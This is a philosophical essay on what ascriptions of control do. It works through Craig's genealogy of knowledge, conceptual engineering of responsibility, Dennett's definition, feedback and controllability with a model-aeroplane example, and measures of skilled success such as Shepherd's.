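# The Function of Ascribing Control

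## What it means to ask what an ascription of control does

An ascription of control is a statement or judgement that an agent controls something or is in control. People make such statements about aircraft, epidemics, companies and machines, and several disciplines have technical versions of them. Engineers ask whether a regulator can hold a process at a set value, lawyers ask who controls a company, and psychologists study people's sense that an outcome depends on what they do. Philosophers have mostly come to control through moral responsibility, since many of them take control to be a condition of blame. They usually ask what must be true for an agent to have control. One can also ask what people gain by saying that an agent has it. One answer, the functional account, is that ascribing control serves to indicate an agent's ability to bring the world into line with its goals.

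A first officer who hears that the captain has control lets go of the yoke and relies on the captain to fly the aircraft. "The fire is out of control" means that nobody has control of the fire, because the crews can no longer keep it where they want it. People who live downwind learn that they have nobody to rely on, and that they should leave and warn the neighbours. Someone who hears that "she controls the budget" knows that he can ask her for money, offer her something in return or, if he thinks she is about to waste the money, try to stop her.

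These uses are distinct from what the sentences mean. The meaning of "she controls the budget" is what competent English speakers understand by it. Its truth conditions are the circumstances that would make it true, perhaps that she can move money between headings without anyone's approval. The function of the ascription is what making it does for speakers and hearers. The sentence means the same thing when nobody wants any money, and it would be true of a treasurer who controlled the budget in secret even if no one ever said it. Two people can also agree about whom to ask for money and still disagree about whether a treasurer whose decisions the board can overturn controls the budget. It is therefore an open question how far facts about function can help with that disagreement.

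### Craig on knowledge

The method comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Edward Craig (1990) gave up the standard project of analysing what it is to know something. He started instead from a hypothesis about the needs the concept of knowledge serves, that people call someone a knower to identify them as a good informant, and built the concept up from there.

*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) sets out Craig's argument as a model with two stages. The model starts from an imagined small community whose members talk face to face, cooperate, depend on one another for information and differ in their skills. One of them, the inquirer, needs to know whether a tiger is approaching the village and cannot find out alone. For Craig, a helpful label would pick out someone who is as likely to be right as the inquirer's needs require,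 is honest, can get the inquirer to believe the answer, is within reach here and now, is understandable to the inquirer, and has some detectable sign of being a good informant. For tigers, that sign might be a position at the top of a tree. The typical case has all six elements, but the label keeps its use when some are missing, so Craig does not offer them as a definition.

The rest of the model explains how a label tied so closely to one inquirer's needs could turn into the ordinary concept of knowledge. People begin to apply it to themselves when someone asks who knows. They also recommend informants to others with different needs, and an informant they can recommend to everybody has to satisfy even the most demanding inquirer. So the standard rises and excludes lucky guessers. Later, people come to treat a recommendation itself as a sign of a good informant, and people acting as a group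 stop caring whether they can each get the information, as long as one of them can. Craig calls this process objectivisation and does not present it as history, since the circumstances that make such a label useful still exist. The evidence for the hypothesis is how much it explains about how people now talk about knowledge, such as why standards vary with context and why rival analyses each get something right although all have counterexamples.

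Craig wrote about knowledge, but a similar story can be told about control. Suppose a village has a sluice gate on its stream. A farmer with a dry field wants the gate open but cannot open it alone, so the farmer needs a label for someone who can get it open and is within reach today. The farmer then recommends this person to a miller, who wants the gate shut, and to a neighbour, who wants it half open during floods. Only someone who can put the gate in any position, even in bad weather, is worth recommending to all three. The requirements of a wide choice of outcomes and dependable success thus come from the story rather than from a definition, much as the exclusion of luck does in Craig's. The parallel fails in one respect, because a good informant has to be honest, whereas a label for control is just as useful when the person at the gate is an enemy. The villagers then know whom to bargain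 with or stop.

Other philosophers have proposed other functions for the word "knows": signalling that an inquiry is over, giving assurance, or separating blameless from blameworthy conduct. Kusch and McKenna respond with a comparison to tools. A screwdriver's designated function is to turn screws, though its shape also makes it usable as a murder weapon. A Swiss Army knife has several designated functions of equal rank. A beer glass has a primary function, holding liquid, and a secondary one, looking good. Kusch and McKenna allow that knowledge ascriptions may resemble the Swiss Army knife, with two or more functions that can't be reduced to one. Ascriptions of control could also have more than one function, and settling blame is the obvious candidate for a second.

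### Choosing a concept by its function

Craig mainly wanted to explain a concept that people already have. Conceptual engineering uses the same kind of finding to assess and revise concepts in light of what people need them for. It works on conceptions, which are particular proposals about what a concept's content should be. Van de Poel (2025), who doubts that control as such has any single function, describes the method in four steps in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*: identify the dominant conception, establish which functions the concept serves or ought to serve, find where the dominant conception fails to serve them, and propose a better one.

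Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, apply this way of thinking to responsibility. They begin with the dispute over responsibility gaps, which are cases where harms, here caused by autonomous machines, seem to call for blame although no one fairly deserves it. Whether such gaps exist depends on what responsibility requires. They argue that consulting the ordinary concept will not settle this, because the concept people have may not be the one they ought to have. So they ask what the concept is for, list six functions, and compare two conceptions against the list. One makes people responsible only for what they control in a demanding sense, in which the machine's behaviour responds to their plans and interventions. The other, taken from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, requires only that people initiate the machine's work and supervise it, much as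 a parent supervises a small child.

| Function of "responsible" | What it lets people do | Himmelreich and Köhler on whether supervision is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Assess a person by a record of their conduct | Yes, perhaps better than demanding control, since people rightly judge one another for habits and unintentional omissions |
| Answerability | Settle who owes an explanation, for instance when a bridge collapses | Yes, since supervisors already have to answer for what they supervise |
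| Communication and education | Express moral norms and teach them | Yes, since a supervisor can pass the lesson on to the machine |
| Desert | Settle which punishment, reward or treatment is just | Plausibly |
| Incentive | Give people reasons to behave well | Yes, since the user trains the machine |
| Compensation | Settle who pays for damage | Yes, since payment need not depend on control at all |

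Desert is the hard case, because it is natural to think that nobody deserves punishment for what they did not control. Himmelreich and Köhler reply with two examples. In the first, an adult initiates a bank robbery and then stays in the background while a child does most of the work and badly hurts a bystander. In the second, someone presses a button on a machine that has a small but real chance of killing a person, and a person dies. Both culprits still seem to deserve blame, so people can be blamed for outcomes they did not control in a demanding sense. But both did something plainly wrong at the outset. The dispute started with a different case, in which a carefully tested machine fails in a way no one could have foreseen and its operator has done nothing plainly wrong.

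They further reply that the concept of desert may need revising too. They call the approach "infectious" because anyone who examines the functions of one concept soon has to examine those of related concepts. Control is one of these, and Köhler, Mecacci and Veluwenkamp have since devoted a study to it.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, distinguish several senses of "function". A concept's etiological function is the effect that explains why the concept exists or persists, and its system function is its contribution to the capacities of some larger whole. Neither gives anyone a reason to adopt the concept. Queloz (2022) addresses this problem in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, which asks why people should recognise the authority of a concept that engineers recommend to them. Queloz's answer is the concern-relative function. A concept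 has one when applying it in favourable circumstances produces an effect that helps to satisfy a present concern of its users. Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that people's concerns may be bad ones. They prefer normative functions, which are effects that give people good reason to have the concept whatever they happen to care about.

Queloz's sense is the most useful of these for describing what ascriptions of control do. People who want something changed or kept as it is learn from an ascription of control who can do it, which helps them get what they want. This helps an extortionist as well as an honest applicant for funds. That is a fair point to raise when someone proposes to reform the concept, but the extortionist has still learned who can give him what he wants.

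### Direction of fit and the functional account

The reference to goals in the functional account relies on a distinction that Elizabeth Anscombe drew in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up with the same words on them. If the man buys margarine when "butter" is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, ought to match the world, whereas with an intention or a goal, the world has to change for the two to match.

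People consult someone who knows something because that person's mind fits the world on that point. Someone who controls something can instead make the world fit their mind, so what they want makes a difference to everyone the outcome affects.

On the functional account, a speaker who says that an agent A controls X indicates to hearers that A is able to bring X into line with A's goals. An ability is more than one success, so the speaker indicates a conditional fact, namely that in most of the circumstances that matter, X would come to be in any of various states if A made that state a goal. The range of A's control is the number of different states for which this holds, and its reliability is the proportion of the relevant circumstances in which it holds. For example, a treasurer who can set travel spending at any of ten levels, and who gets the level she wants in nineteen years out of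 twenty, has a fairly wide range and high reliability. The account does not specify how much range or reliability an agent needs before the word "controls" is true of them.

### Four questions to put to a case

*Whose goals are they?* If the treasurer only signs what the board has already decided, the applicant who approaches her has gone to the wrong person. Control often runs through intermediaries, as when a general's orders reach the privates through a commander (tsvibt, 2022). Machines make the question harder. A thermostat holds a room at a temperature that somebody else chose. Whether the thermostat controls the temperature, or only the person who set the dial does, depends in part on whether a device can have goals of its own.

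*Range of outcomes.* An agent limited to a single outcome seems to have no control. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014), which develops a logic for groups of agents, distinguishes control from ability for this reason. An agent might be said to be able to bring about a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, but no agent controls one. In the logic, agents control variables, to which they can assign values, and an agent may also have the power to transfer a variable to someone else. Hearers can also use information about this second-order control. For example, an applicant who fails to persuade the treasurer may do better with whoever appoints treasurers.

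*How reliable is success, and against which disturbances?* A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that pushes the outcome away from the goal. tsvibt describes a room with the thermostat at 90°F and a window air conditioner running. The room still gets hot. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature but makes the furnace work noticeably harder, which tsvibt counts as a sort of control and calls "control amplitude". On the functional account, it is hard to see this as control of the temperature, because someone who wants a cool room cannot rely on the air conditioner to provide one. The air conditioner is a disturbance that the furnace has enough power to absorb. Without the furnace, the same air conditioner might cool the room well, so a claim about reliability is not very informative until the speaker and hearer have some set of disturbances in mind.

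An ascription of control sometimes seems to tell the hearer nothing they can act on. Mikkel Gerken has raised this problem for accounts of knowledge like Craig's. Nobody can consult Galileo after hearing that he knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun. Similarly, hearing that Napoleon controlled northern Italy in 1806 doesn't help anyone find a ruler to bargain with. Kusch and McKenna reply that once the concept of knowledge has become objective, people can also use it to talk about who was, will be or might be a good informant for other audiences. The same reply applies to the remark about Napoleon's control.

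The functional account applies less well to an example from tsvibt, in which a desire for ice cream controls where someone is walking. No one can ask a desire for a favour, or warn it. Citing the desire explains the walker's path, and tsvibt takes control in general to be whatever lies behind explanations of that kind. This explanatory use may grow partly out of the practical one. Kusch and McKenna point out, in discussing knowledge, that taking Smith to be a good informant about tigers also helps to explain and predict what Smith does. Similarly, knowing that the treasurer can move money helps to explain where the money went. But the only agent in the ice cream case is the walker, and the desire is already the walker's own goal. It is more natural to see the case as a further use of the word "control" than to stretch the functional account to cover it.

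### How much a function can settle

The main limit of the method is that several conceptions may serve one function equally well. This has already happened in epistemology, where some argue from Craig's hypothesis to contextualism, the view that the standard for knowing depends on the speaker's context. For example, someone with good but inconclusive evidence that Isla was at a party last night will vouch for it to a friend over lunch, but not in a statement to the police. John MacFarlane argues from the same hypothesis to relativism, on which people assess an old ascription of knowledge by whatever standard is in force when they assess it. Nobody then has to remember which standard applied to which remark. The contextualist can answer that remembering is worth the trouble, because a person who remembers that the standard was low will not rely on the informant when the stakes are high. Kusch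 and McKenna find both accounts plausible and do not choose between them.

The same thing can happen with control. Suppose that one conception requires an agent to succeed against every ordinary disturbance, while another requires only as much reliability as the hearer needs for their purposes. With either conception, the farmer will usually find the right person at the sluice gate, and the two differ in cases that few farmers have reason to ask about. A third conception, on which everyone whose actions affect the gate controls it, does much worse. It would apply to children who throw stones at the gate from the bank, so the farmer could no longer use the label to find out whom to ask. The function gives a good reason to reject this third conception, but no reason to prefer either of the other two. Choosing between them requires something else, such as a second function or the tests that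 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for any refined concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

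## Causing and controlling a model aeroplane

The farmer at the sluice gate had no use for a label that fits everyone whose actions affect the gate. But scientists often usefully call something a control because of its effects. A radio-controlled model aeroplane is a convenient example for comparing these two uses of the word.

A pilot stands in a field and flies a model aeroplane with a transmitter. One stick changes the speed of the motor and the other moves flaps on the wings and tail, so the pilot can make the plane climb, dive, turn and land. A west wind also pushes the plane eastwards. If the plane flies out of radio range, it stops responding to the sticks.

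### Dennett's definition

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that an agent A controls a thing B exactly when A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, quotes this definition along with a rider that if B could be in some state, and A wants it there but has no means of putting it there, then to that extent A does not control B. Control therefore comes in degrees. The pilot of a fixed-wing plane cannot make it hover, but this does not reduce the pilot's control because hovering is outside the plane's normal range. A jammed rudder does reduce it, provided that the normal range is that of a plane in working order.

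Dennett's definition gives truth conditions and fits the functional account well. If the definition is right, someone who hears that the pilot controls the plane learns that it will go where the pilot wants.

The wind also affects the plane's path, and in a strong gust it affects it more than the pilot does. But the wind has no goal for where the plane should be. Treating wherever the plane ends up as the wind's goal would make the wind succeed every time, but only because the goal was picked to fit the result. If the goal were a farmhouse to the north instead, the wind would still blow from the west.

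Once the plane is out of range, the pilot still wants it back and it can still turn round, but the pilot cannot make it turn. The pilot's earlier commands still affect the plane, which may keep climbing, for instance, because the last signal left the elevator up. So the pilot is one cause of where the plane goes next but does not control it. Gravity and the air do not control it either. The plane is out of control, like a fire that crews can no longer contain.

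Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causation and control are different. A paper dart is a simple ballistic case. The person who throws it causes the whole flight but cannot change it after letting go. In still air, a good thrower may be able to land it in any of several places, in which case they have some control over where it lands. But they exercise all of that control before the release, and a gust can undo it.

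An able pilot also has to know what the sticks do. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a discussion card for people who develop AI for the British military, adds a requirement of knowledge to Dennett's definition, following the ethicist Deane Baker. Someone who does not know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, does not control the device, although another user who knows about the switch could. Similarly, a child who picks up the transmitter has the same sticks and radio link as the pilot, but does not know how to use them and so cannot help someone who wants the plane landed.

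### Control as causal influence

On the rival view, controlling something means making a systematic difference to it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for free will. An agent must have intentional agency (acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires), alternatives to choose from, and "causal control" over its actions. An agent has causal control over an action if a mental state, such as an intention, makes the difference to whether the action happens. This means that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with the same intention in other similar circumstances. List's example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee.

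List gives a similar analysis in terms of control variables, which the philosopher Adina Roskies defines as quantities whose changes bring systematic changes in other quantities of interest. By that definition alone, wind speed is a control variable for the plane's drift, since doubling the wind doubles the distance the plane drifts each second. List does not conclude that the wind controls anything, because in List's sense only agents have causal control, and they have it over their own actions. List's result still differs from Dennett's when the plane is out of range. The pilot's intentions still make the difference to whether the pilot's thumb moves, so the pilot keeps causal control over the thumb despite losing control over the plane. The two conditionals also concern a single intention and a single action, so they don't specify how many outcomes the agent could have brought about, which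 List covers with the separate condition about alternatives.

The causal notion helps in choosing between explanations. A person's arm goes up because of an intention to vote "yes", and also because of a very detailed state of the brain. List cites John Campbell's view that the psychological state is the control variable and that there are no control variables for the action at the physical level. The brain state is too specific, since the arm would still have gone up if slightly different neurons had fired. The choice also matters in practice, because giving people information or a motive usually changes what they do more effectively than acting on their brains directly. List applies the same reasoning to AI systems. If the best explanation of what a system does sometimes cites its goals and representations, and not only the low-level states of its algorithm, then the system meets the condition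 of causal control.

Biologists speak of control even where nobody has intentions. Insulin makes organs take up glucose, makes the liver and muscles store it as glycogen, and promotes the building of fat while inhibiting its breakdown. It coordinates these effects, since all of them help the body store energy after a meal. A hormone that promoted both the building and the breakdown of fat would have as many effects, but it would not coordinate them. In fruit flies, certain genes each switch on the other genes that a particular part of the body needs, and mutations in them can produce flies with legs growing from their heads. A cell contains countless causes, and calling a few of them "controls" directs researchers to the ones that coordinate the rest, where a single intervention can change a whole process.

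One can distinguish this kind of control from mere influence without mentioning goals. In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, Winning builds on Donald MacKay's suggestion that a controlling signal has a large effect on a process while supplying little of its energy. Winning adds that the effect must depend systematically on the condition that set off the signal. The radio link passes this test because its signal is faint and the onboard battery supplies the energy, whereas the wind supplies the energy of its own push. But the test suits signals in cells better than it suits agents, since someone who pushes a toy car across the floor by hand supplies all of the energy and still controls the car.

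The plural noun "controls" helps relate the two notions. A cockpit has controls, and a pilot uses them to control the plane. A control variable is a control in the cockpit sense, something that an agent could use to bring about a result. Insulin is one for a doctor who can inject it, and wind speed would be one for anybody who could change the wind. Research into causes thus finds the controls, and ascribing control to an agent indicates that the agent can use some of them. The farmer needed an ascription of control, while an engineer who designs a better sluice gate needs a statement about causes.

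### Keeping to a goal without a choice of goals

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, describes a kind of control that requires more than causal influence but less than Dennett's definition does. Teleological control is the ability to stay on course and reach a goal despite obstacles. An agent can have it without being able to act otherwise. Usher illustrates it with an example from William James, in which iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall that separates him from Juliet.

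Usher connects this with what James Woodward calls robust causation. A cause brings about its effect robustly if the effect would still have occurred in somewhat different background circumstances. Usher proposes that robustness can be measured by taking the situations most similar to the actual one and finding the fraction in which the effect occurs. This measure is close to what the functional account calls reliability.

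Suppose that a steering fault leaves the model plane able to reach only a field to the east, though the pilot can still correct for gusts on the way. The pilot has teleological control over the plane's arrival in that field. On Dennett's definition the pilot's control is very limited, because the pilot cannot get the plane to any of the many other places it could normally reach. The missing alternatives may not matter for Usher's purpose, which is to say when people are responsible for what they bring about. But they matter a great deal to someone who wants the plane to land elsewhere. That person can rely on the pilot's reaching the eastern field, and can plan around it, but gains nothing by asking for a different destination. Teleological control requires reliability but not a range of reachable outcomes, so ascribing it to someone is closer to giving a hearer a forecast than to naming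 a person to approach.

The wind lacks even this kind of control, because nothing in it corrects for a gust in the wrong direction. According to Usher, such corrections are typically made by a feedback loop, which brings a system to the same state from many different starting states. Feedback does not require a person, since a model plane can carry a device that provides it.

### An autopilot that holds altitude

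Suppose the pilot switches on an autopilot and sets it to hold the plane at 100 metres. This target altitude is the set point. A pressure sensor measures the actual altitude. The autopilot subtracts the measured altitude from the set point and makes the plane climb or descend according to the difference. This changes the altitude and therefore the next measurement, forming a feedback loop. Sinking air is a disturbance because it pushes the plane away from the set point.

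In the simplest design, the plane's rate of climb through the air is proportional to the error. Write h for the altitude, h' for its rate of change, h* for the set point, d for the speed at which the air is sinking, and k for the strength of the correction:

h' = k(h* − h) − d

The altitude stops changing (h' = 0) when k(h* − h) = d, so the plane settles d/k below the set point. If the air sinks at 2 metres per second and k is 0.5 per second, the plane settles 4 metres too low, at 96 metres. With k = 2 per second, it settles 1 metre too low. Without the autopilot, the sinking air would take it down 20 metres in ten seconds.

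The error never disappears while the air is sinking, because the error produces the correction. With k = 0.5, a plane that is 4 metres too low climbs through the air at 2 metres per second, which is how fast the air is sinking. With k = 2, it climbs at the same rate when it is only 1 metre too low. A larger k gives a smaller error, but in a real plane the sensor and the flaps respond with some delay, and too strong a correction makes the plane overshoot and oscillate. The motor also limits the correction. If the plane can climb at no more than 3 metres per second and the air sinks at 5, the plane loses altitude whatever the value of k.

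Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that people misdescribe devices such as the Watt governor, the paper's main example, when they take control to mean holding a variable constant. The governor regulated steam engines. The engine spins a spindle with two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and let in more steam. Textbooks commonly describe the governor as keeping the engine at a constant speed when, for instance, a factory connects another loom. Weinberger shows that this is impossible because the angle of the arms both measures the speed and sets the valve. If the speed stayed the same, so would the angle and the amount of steam. An engine driving more looms needs more steam, and the governor supplies it only because the engine is running a little slower.

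The speed settles when the turning force from the steam equals the opposing force from the load. Weinberger therefore describes the governor as matching the steam to the load, much as the autopilot matches the plane's climb to the sinking of the air. Another argument is that forcing the variable to stay constant would destroy the mechanism. If someone hung the model plane from a cable at exactly 100 metres, the autopilot would measure no error and would stop responding to sinking air.

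Some controllers do hold a variable at the set point, as Weinberger acknowledges. An integral controller, such as the cruise control in a car, adds up past errors and corrects for the total as well as for the present error. In steadily sinking air, such an autopilot would keep increasing its correction until no error remained, and it would settle at exactly 100 metres. Engineers did not achieve this kind of control until the 1920s. Since only some controllers provide constancy, it is a poor candidate for what control means.

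On the functional account, a goal can be a climb, a landing or a supply of steam that keeps up with demand, as well as a fixed altitude. How much error is acceptable depends on what people want from the plane. An autopilot that is 4 metres out is good enough for photographing the field, but not for flying between two cables at 98.5 and 101.5 metres.

### What the controls can reach

Feedback does not help if the controls cannot bring about the desired state. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for whether they can. It applies to a system with n variables, listed in a vector x, that changes according to x' = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, the matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and the matrix B describes how the input affects them. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman proved that it is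 controllable exactly when the matrix made up of B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. With two variables and one input, this means that B and AB are not zero and do not lie along the same line.

One system that passes has two variables, the plane's altitude h and its vertical speed v, and an input u that changes the vertical speed, so h' = v and v' = u. The matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), B is (0, 1), and AB is (1, 0). The columns B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The pilot directly changes only the vertical speed, which in turn changes the altitude.

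Now suppose that two planes respond to the same transmitter and that each command changes both altitudes at the same rate, so that h₁' = u and h₂' = u. Every entry in A is zero and B is (1, 1), so AB is (0, 0). The rank is 1 rather than the required 2, so the system fails the test for controllability. If the planes start at 100 and 80 metres, the gap between them stays at 20 metres, so the pilot can bring either one to 150 metres but not both at once. The pilot is still the right person to ask for someone who wants one of the planes at 150 metres, provided nobody wants the other there at the same time.

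Controllability is close to Dennett's definition, but it doesn't require anyone to want anything. *Theory*, an introduction to the control of networks, describes control as an input that changes a system's behaviour in a desired way, but Kalman's equations contain no term for the desire. The test requires only that a suitable input exists, even if nobody knows what it is, and that input may be far beyond what the motor can deliver. The plane can also reach some states only for a moment, such as being at 100 metres while climbing at 5 metres per second, because the climb immediately changes its height.

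The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), identified a different limit in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator needs to cope with a given number of disturbances. The table below gives the plane's change in altitude, in metres per second, for three states of the air and three commands.

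| State of the air | Climb at 2 | Fly level | Descend at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking at 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Still | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Rising at 2 | +4 | +2 | 0 |

A regulator with all three commands can get a zero in every row. If the "descend" command fails, the best outcome it can get in rising air is +2, so the altitude no longer stays the same in all conditions. With only one command left, each state of the air produces a different outcome. In any table where no column contains the same outcome twice, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For three disturbances and two responses, this minimum is 1.5, so there must be at least two different outcomes.

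The law shows that reliability requires a range of possible actions, not of outcomes. To keep the plane at one altitude in changing air, the autopilot must be able to do many different things and do the right one at the right time. The table assumes a regulator that can detect what the air is doing, but the autopilot measures only altitude, so it cannot respond to sinking air until the plane has started to drop. A plane that could sense the moving air directly could begin to climb before that, which engineers call feedforward control.

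### Whose goal the autopilot serves

Dennett's definition applies to the autopilot only if the autopilot wants something. Gentry reads "wants" broadly, so that having any goal-state counts, and applies the definition to a camera. The autofocus system's goal is for the lens to bring the subject into focus, and it drives the lens into that state. The photographer wants the autofocus to be on, and switches it on. So the photographer controls the autofocus, which controls the lens. By the same reasoning, the pilot controls the autopilot, which controls the altitude.

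Whether a device has a goal in any sense may depend on how it works. Weinberger points out that nothing inside a Watt governor corresponds to a desired speed. An engineer can adjust the speed at which the engine settles under a given load, but the "desired speed" in the textbook equations is a mathematical convenience. An integral controller is different because it cannot add up its past errors without keeping track of the value from which they are measured. The digital autopilot complicates this contrast because it uses proportional control, like the governor, but stores the number 100 and compares each measurement with it. It therefore contains a set point, even though it never settles at 100 metres in sinking air.

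Winning argues that calling a feedback system's internal set point its "goal" adds nothing to the explanation of what the system does. The tendency to move towards that value is a causal disposition like any other, and the equation for the plane's altitude already describes it completely. Winning calls this closed-ended control, in which a fixed relation between inputs and outputs determines every response. Open-ended control means choosing a response because it is appropriate, in a range of circumstances that nobody has listed in advance. Winning says people usually mean open-ended control when they discuss whether a human being is in control.

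The autopilot holds the plane at 100 metres by air pressure, so it would fly straight into a hill that rises to 110 metres. A pilot who had decided to fly at 100 metres would climb, because the pilot chose that altitude for a reason, and the reason no longer applies when a hill is in the way. The autopilot is less rigid than James's iron filings, because it corrects for disturbances, but it cannot find a way round an obstacle as Romeo does.

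More capable machines are harder to classify. Dennett counts anything as an agent with beliefs and desires if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by attributing those states to it. List is more cautious and treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the goals are real. By List's standard, the evidence that the autopilot has goals is weak, because a one-line equation predicts its behaviour just as well. An AI system that found new routes to the same destination whenever someone blocked the old ones would be a better candidate, since its goal might explain much more than a list of its fixed responses would.

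The functional account doesn't need to settle whether a simple autopilot wants anything, as long as it distinguishes range from reliability. The range belongs to the pilot, who could enter 50 metres or 200 instead of 100. The autopilot supplies the reliability, for whichever altitude the pilot picks. A neighbour who finds the plane too noisy at 100 metres should talk to the pilot, so it is more useful to tell the neighbour that the pilot controls the altitude. A photographer who wants to know whether the plane will stay at 100 metres should ask how good the autopilot is, so it is more useful to tell the photographer that the autopilot controls the altitude. If the manufacturer had fixed the altitude and left the pilot only an on/off switch, the neighbour would have to complain to the manufacturer or ask the pilot to switch the autopilot off.

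An autopilot can keep holding a model plane's altitude after the pilot has lost the ability to change it. If the plane goes out of radio range while circling at 100 metres with the autopilot on, the device will keep correcting for sinking air until the battery runs down. People below the plane have reason to want to know both that it will not come down on them just yet and that there is no point in asking the pilot to land it.

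## A lucky shot and a skilled one

Dennett's definition requires that an agent can get a thing into the state the agent wants, but the word "can" leaves it unclear how often the agent has to succeed. Suppose Nora and Colin each take one shot from the three-point line, and both shots go in. Nora has practised this shot for years, while Colin has rarely held a basketball. Both got the ball where they wanted it, but only Nora has control over where her shots go.

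In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), Joshua Shepherd describes 40 per cent as a great success rate for three-point shots in games. Suppose Nora makes 40 per cent of hers and Colin makes 4 per cent. If a coach has to choose one of them to take the last shot of a game, and hears that Nora has control over her shots and Colin doesn't, the coach will choose Nora and have a 40 per cent chance of scoring. If people said that both had control because both had scored, a coach who knew nothing else about them could only pick at random, and the chance would fall to 22 per cent. The opposing coach would have the same trouble deciding whom to guard. Both coaches would start asking which player could score again, and they would need a word other than "control" for that ability.

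### Success that an agent can repeat

Shepherd treats control as success that an agent can repeat. He first developed this view in *The contours of control* (2013) and revised it in the book. The account begins with a plan, which in the paper is the content of an intention. The book widens this to any "plan-state", meaning a state of mind that sets out something to be done, helps move the agent towards doing it, and belongs to the agent as a whole rather than to a part such as the early visual system. Nora's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and make the shot. Her behaviour can match this plan completely or partly.

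The plan must also be able to produce behaviour that matches it, which Shepherd calls causal potency. Causal potency is not enough for control. Suppose a batter called Frankie has never hit a home run. At practice, when his coach puts the ball on a tee, he hits the tee more often than the ball. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. His intention was able to produce a perfect match in exactly those circumstances, because it did. But he had no real control over the home run, just as Colin had none over his basket.

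To find out how much control Frankie has, Shepherd keeps Frankie's intention the same and varies everything else a little. The pitch might come in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. The proportion of these cases in which he hits a home run measures his control. In general, an agent has control to degree r, for a given plan and closeness of match, across a set of circumstances C, if the agent's behaviour matches the plan at least that closely in a proportion r of the circumstances in C. The plan has to play a part in causing the behaviour in each circumstance, and C has to be well selected. One requirement is that C be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result. A set of only one home run and one miss would give Frankie a success rate of 50 per cent.

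An agent's degree of control in carrying out a plan depends on how closely the outcome is required to match the plan. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at the bullseye of a dartboard 100 times. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard used.

This helps with a difficulty for the functional account, which describes control as success in most of the circumstances that matter. Nora misses 60 per cent of her shots. But if nearly all of her misses come within a few inches of the ring, she does get the ball that close most of the time. "Most" is also too strict a standard for a goal as hard as scoring. The coach needs a player who scores much more often than the alternatives, even if she usually misses.

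Shepherd's measure holds the plan fixed, so it covers reliability but not range. John Bishop, another philosopher of action, made range part of exercising control, requiring that a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. Shepherd disagrees, arguing that someone who could carry out one plan in almost any conditions, but no slight variation on it, would still exercise control when carrying it out. Shepherd grants that Bishop's condition picks out something important that people develop as they become skilled. This ability also matters to teammates who want to ask Nora for a different shot.

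### Probability and knowledge

In *Control*, a one-page research poster, Stephen Kearns measures control by probability. On his formula, an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N exactly when the agent's pro-attitudes cause it non-deviantly and make it probable to degree N. Pro-attitudes are states such as desires and intentions that favour something, and "non-deviantly" means, roughly, in the right way and not by a fluke. Kearns's example is a tightrope walker who intends to cross the rope, crosses because of that intention, and was likely to cross once he had it.

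If the probabilities reflect the players' success rates, Nora controls her basket to degree 0.4 and Colin controls his, if at all, to degree 0.04. Shepherd's measure gives the same figures. But an intention cannot cause something that never happens, so on Kearns's formula Nora has no control over the ball's going in when she misses. The formula is therefore more useful for commenting on a shot that has gone in than for choosing who should take the next one. To choose, the coach needs to know what control the players have before anyone shoots.

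The probability also depends on what one takes into account. Given the exact speed and angle at which the ball left Colin's hands, his basket may have been almost certain. One gets 4 per cent only by ignoring those details and considering other shots like it. So Kearns's formula requires a choice of circumstances, as Shepherd's does, and Kearns lists how agents make things probable among the questions still open.

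Kearns also distinguishes three ways in which control over an object comes in degrees. Effectiveness is how reliably the agent produces the result, fineness is how precise the agent's adjustments are, and extent is how many states of affairs concerning the object the agent controls. Nora has finer control if she can put the ball an inch further to the left, and more extensive control if she can control its spin as well as its direction. Both can add to what her teammates can ask of her. If she can choose between three heights of arc and two kinds of spin, they can ask for six different shots. Shepherd's success rate for a single plan measures only effectiveness.

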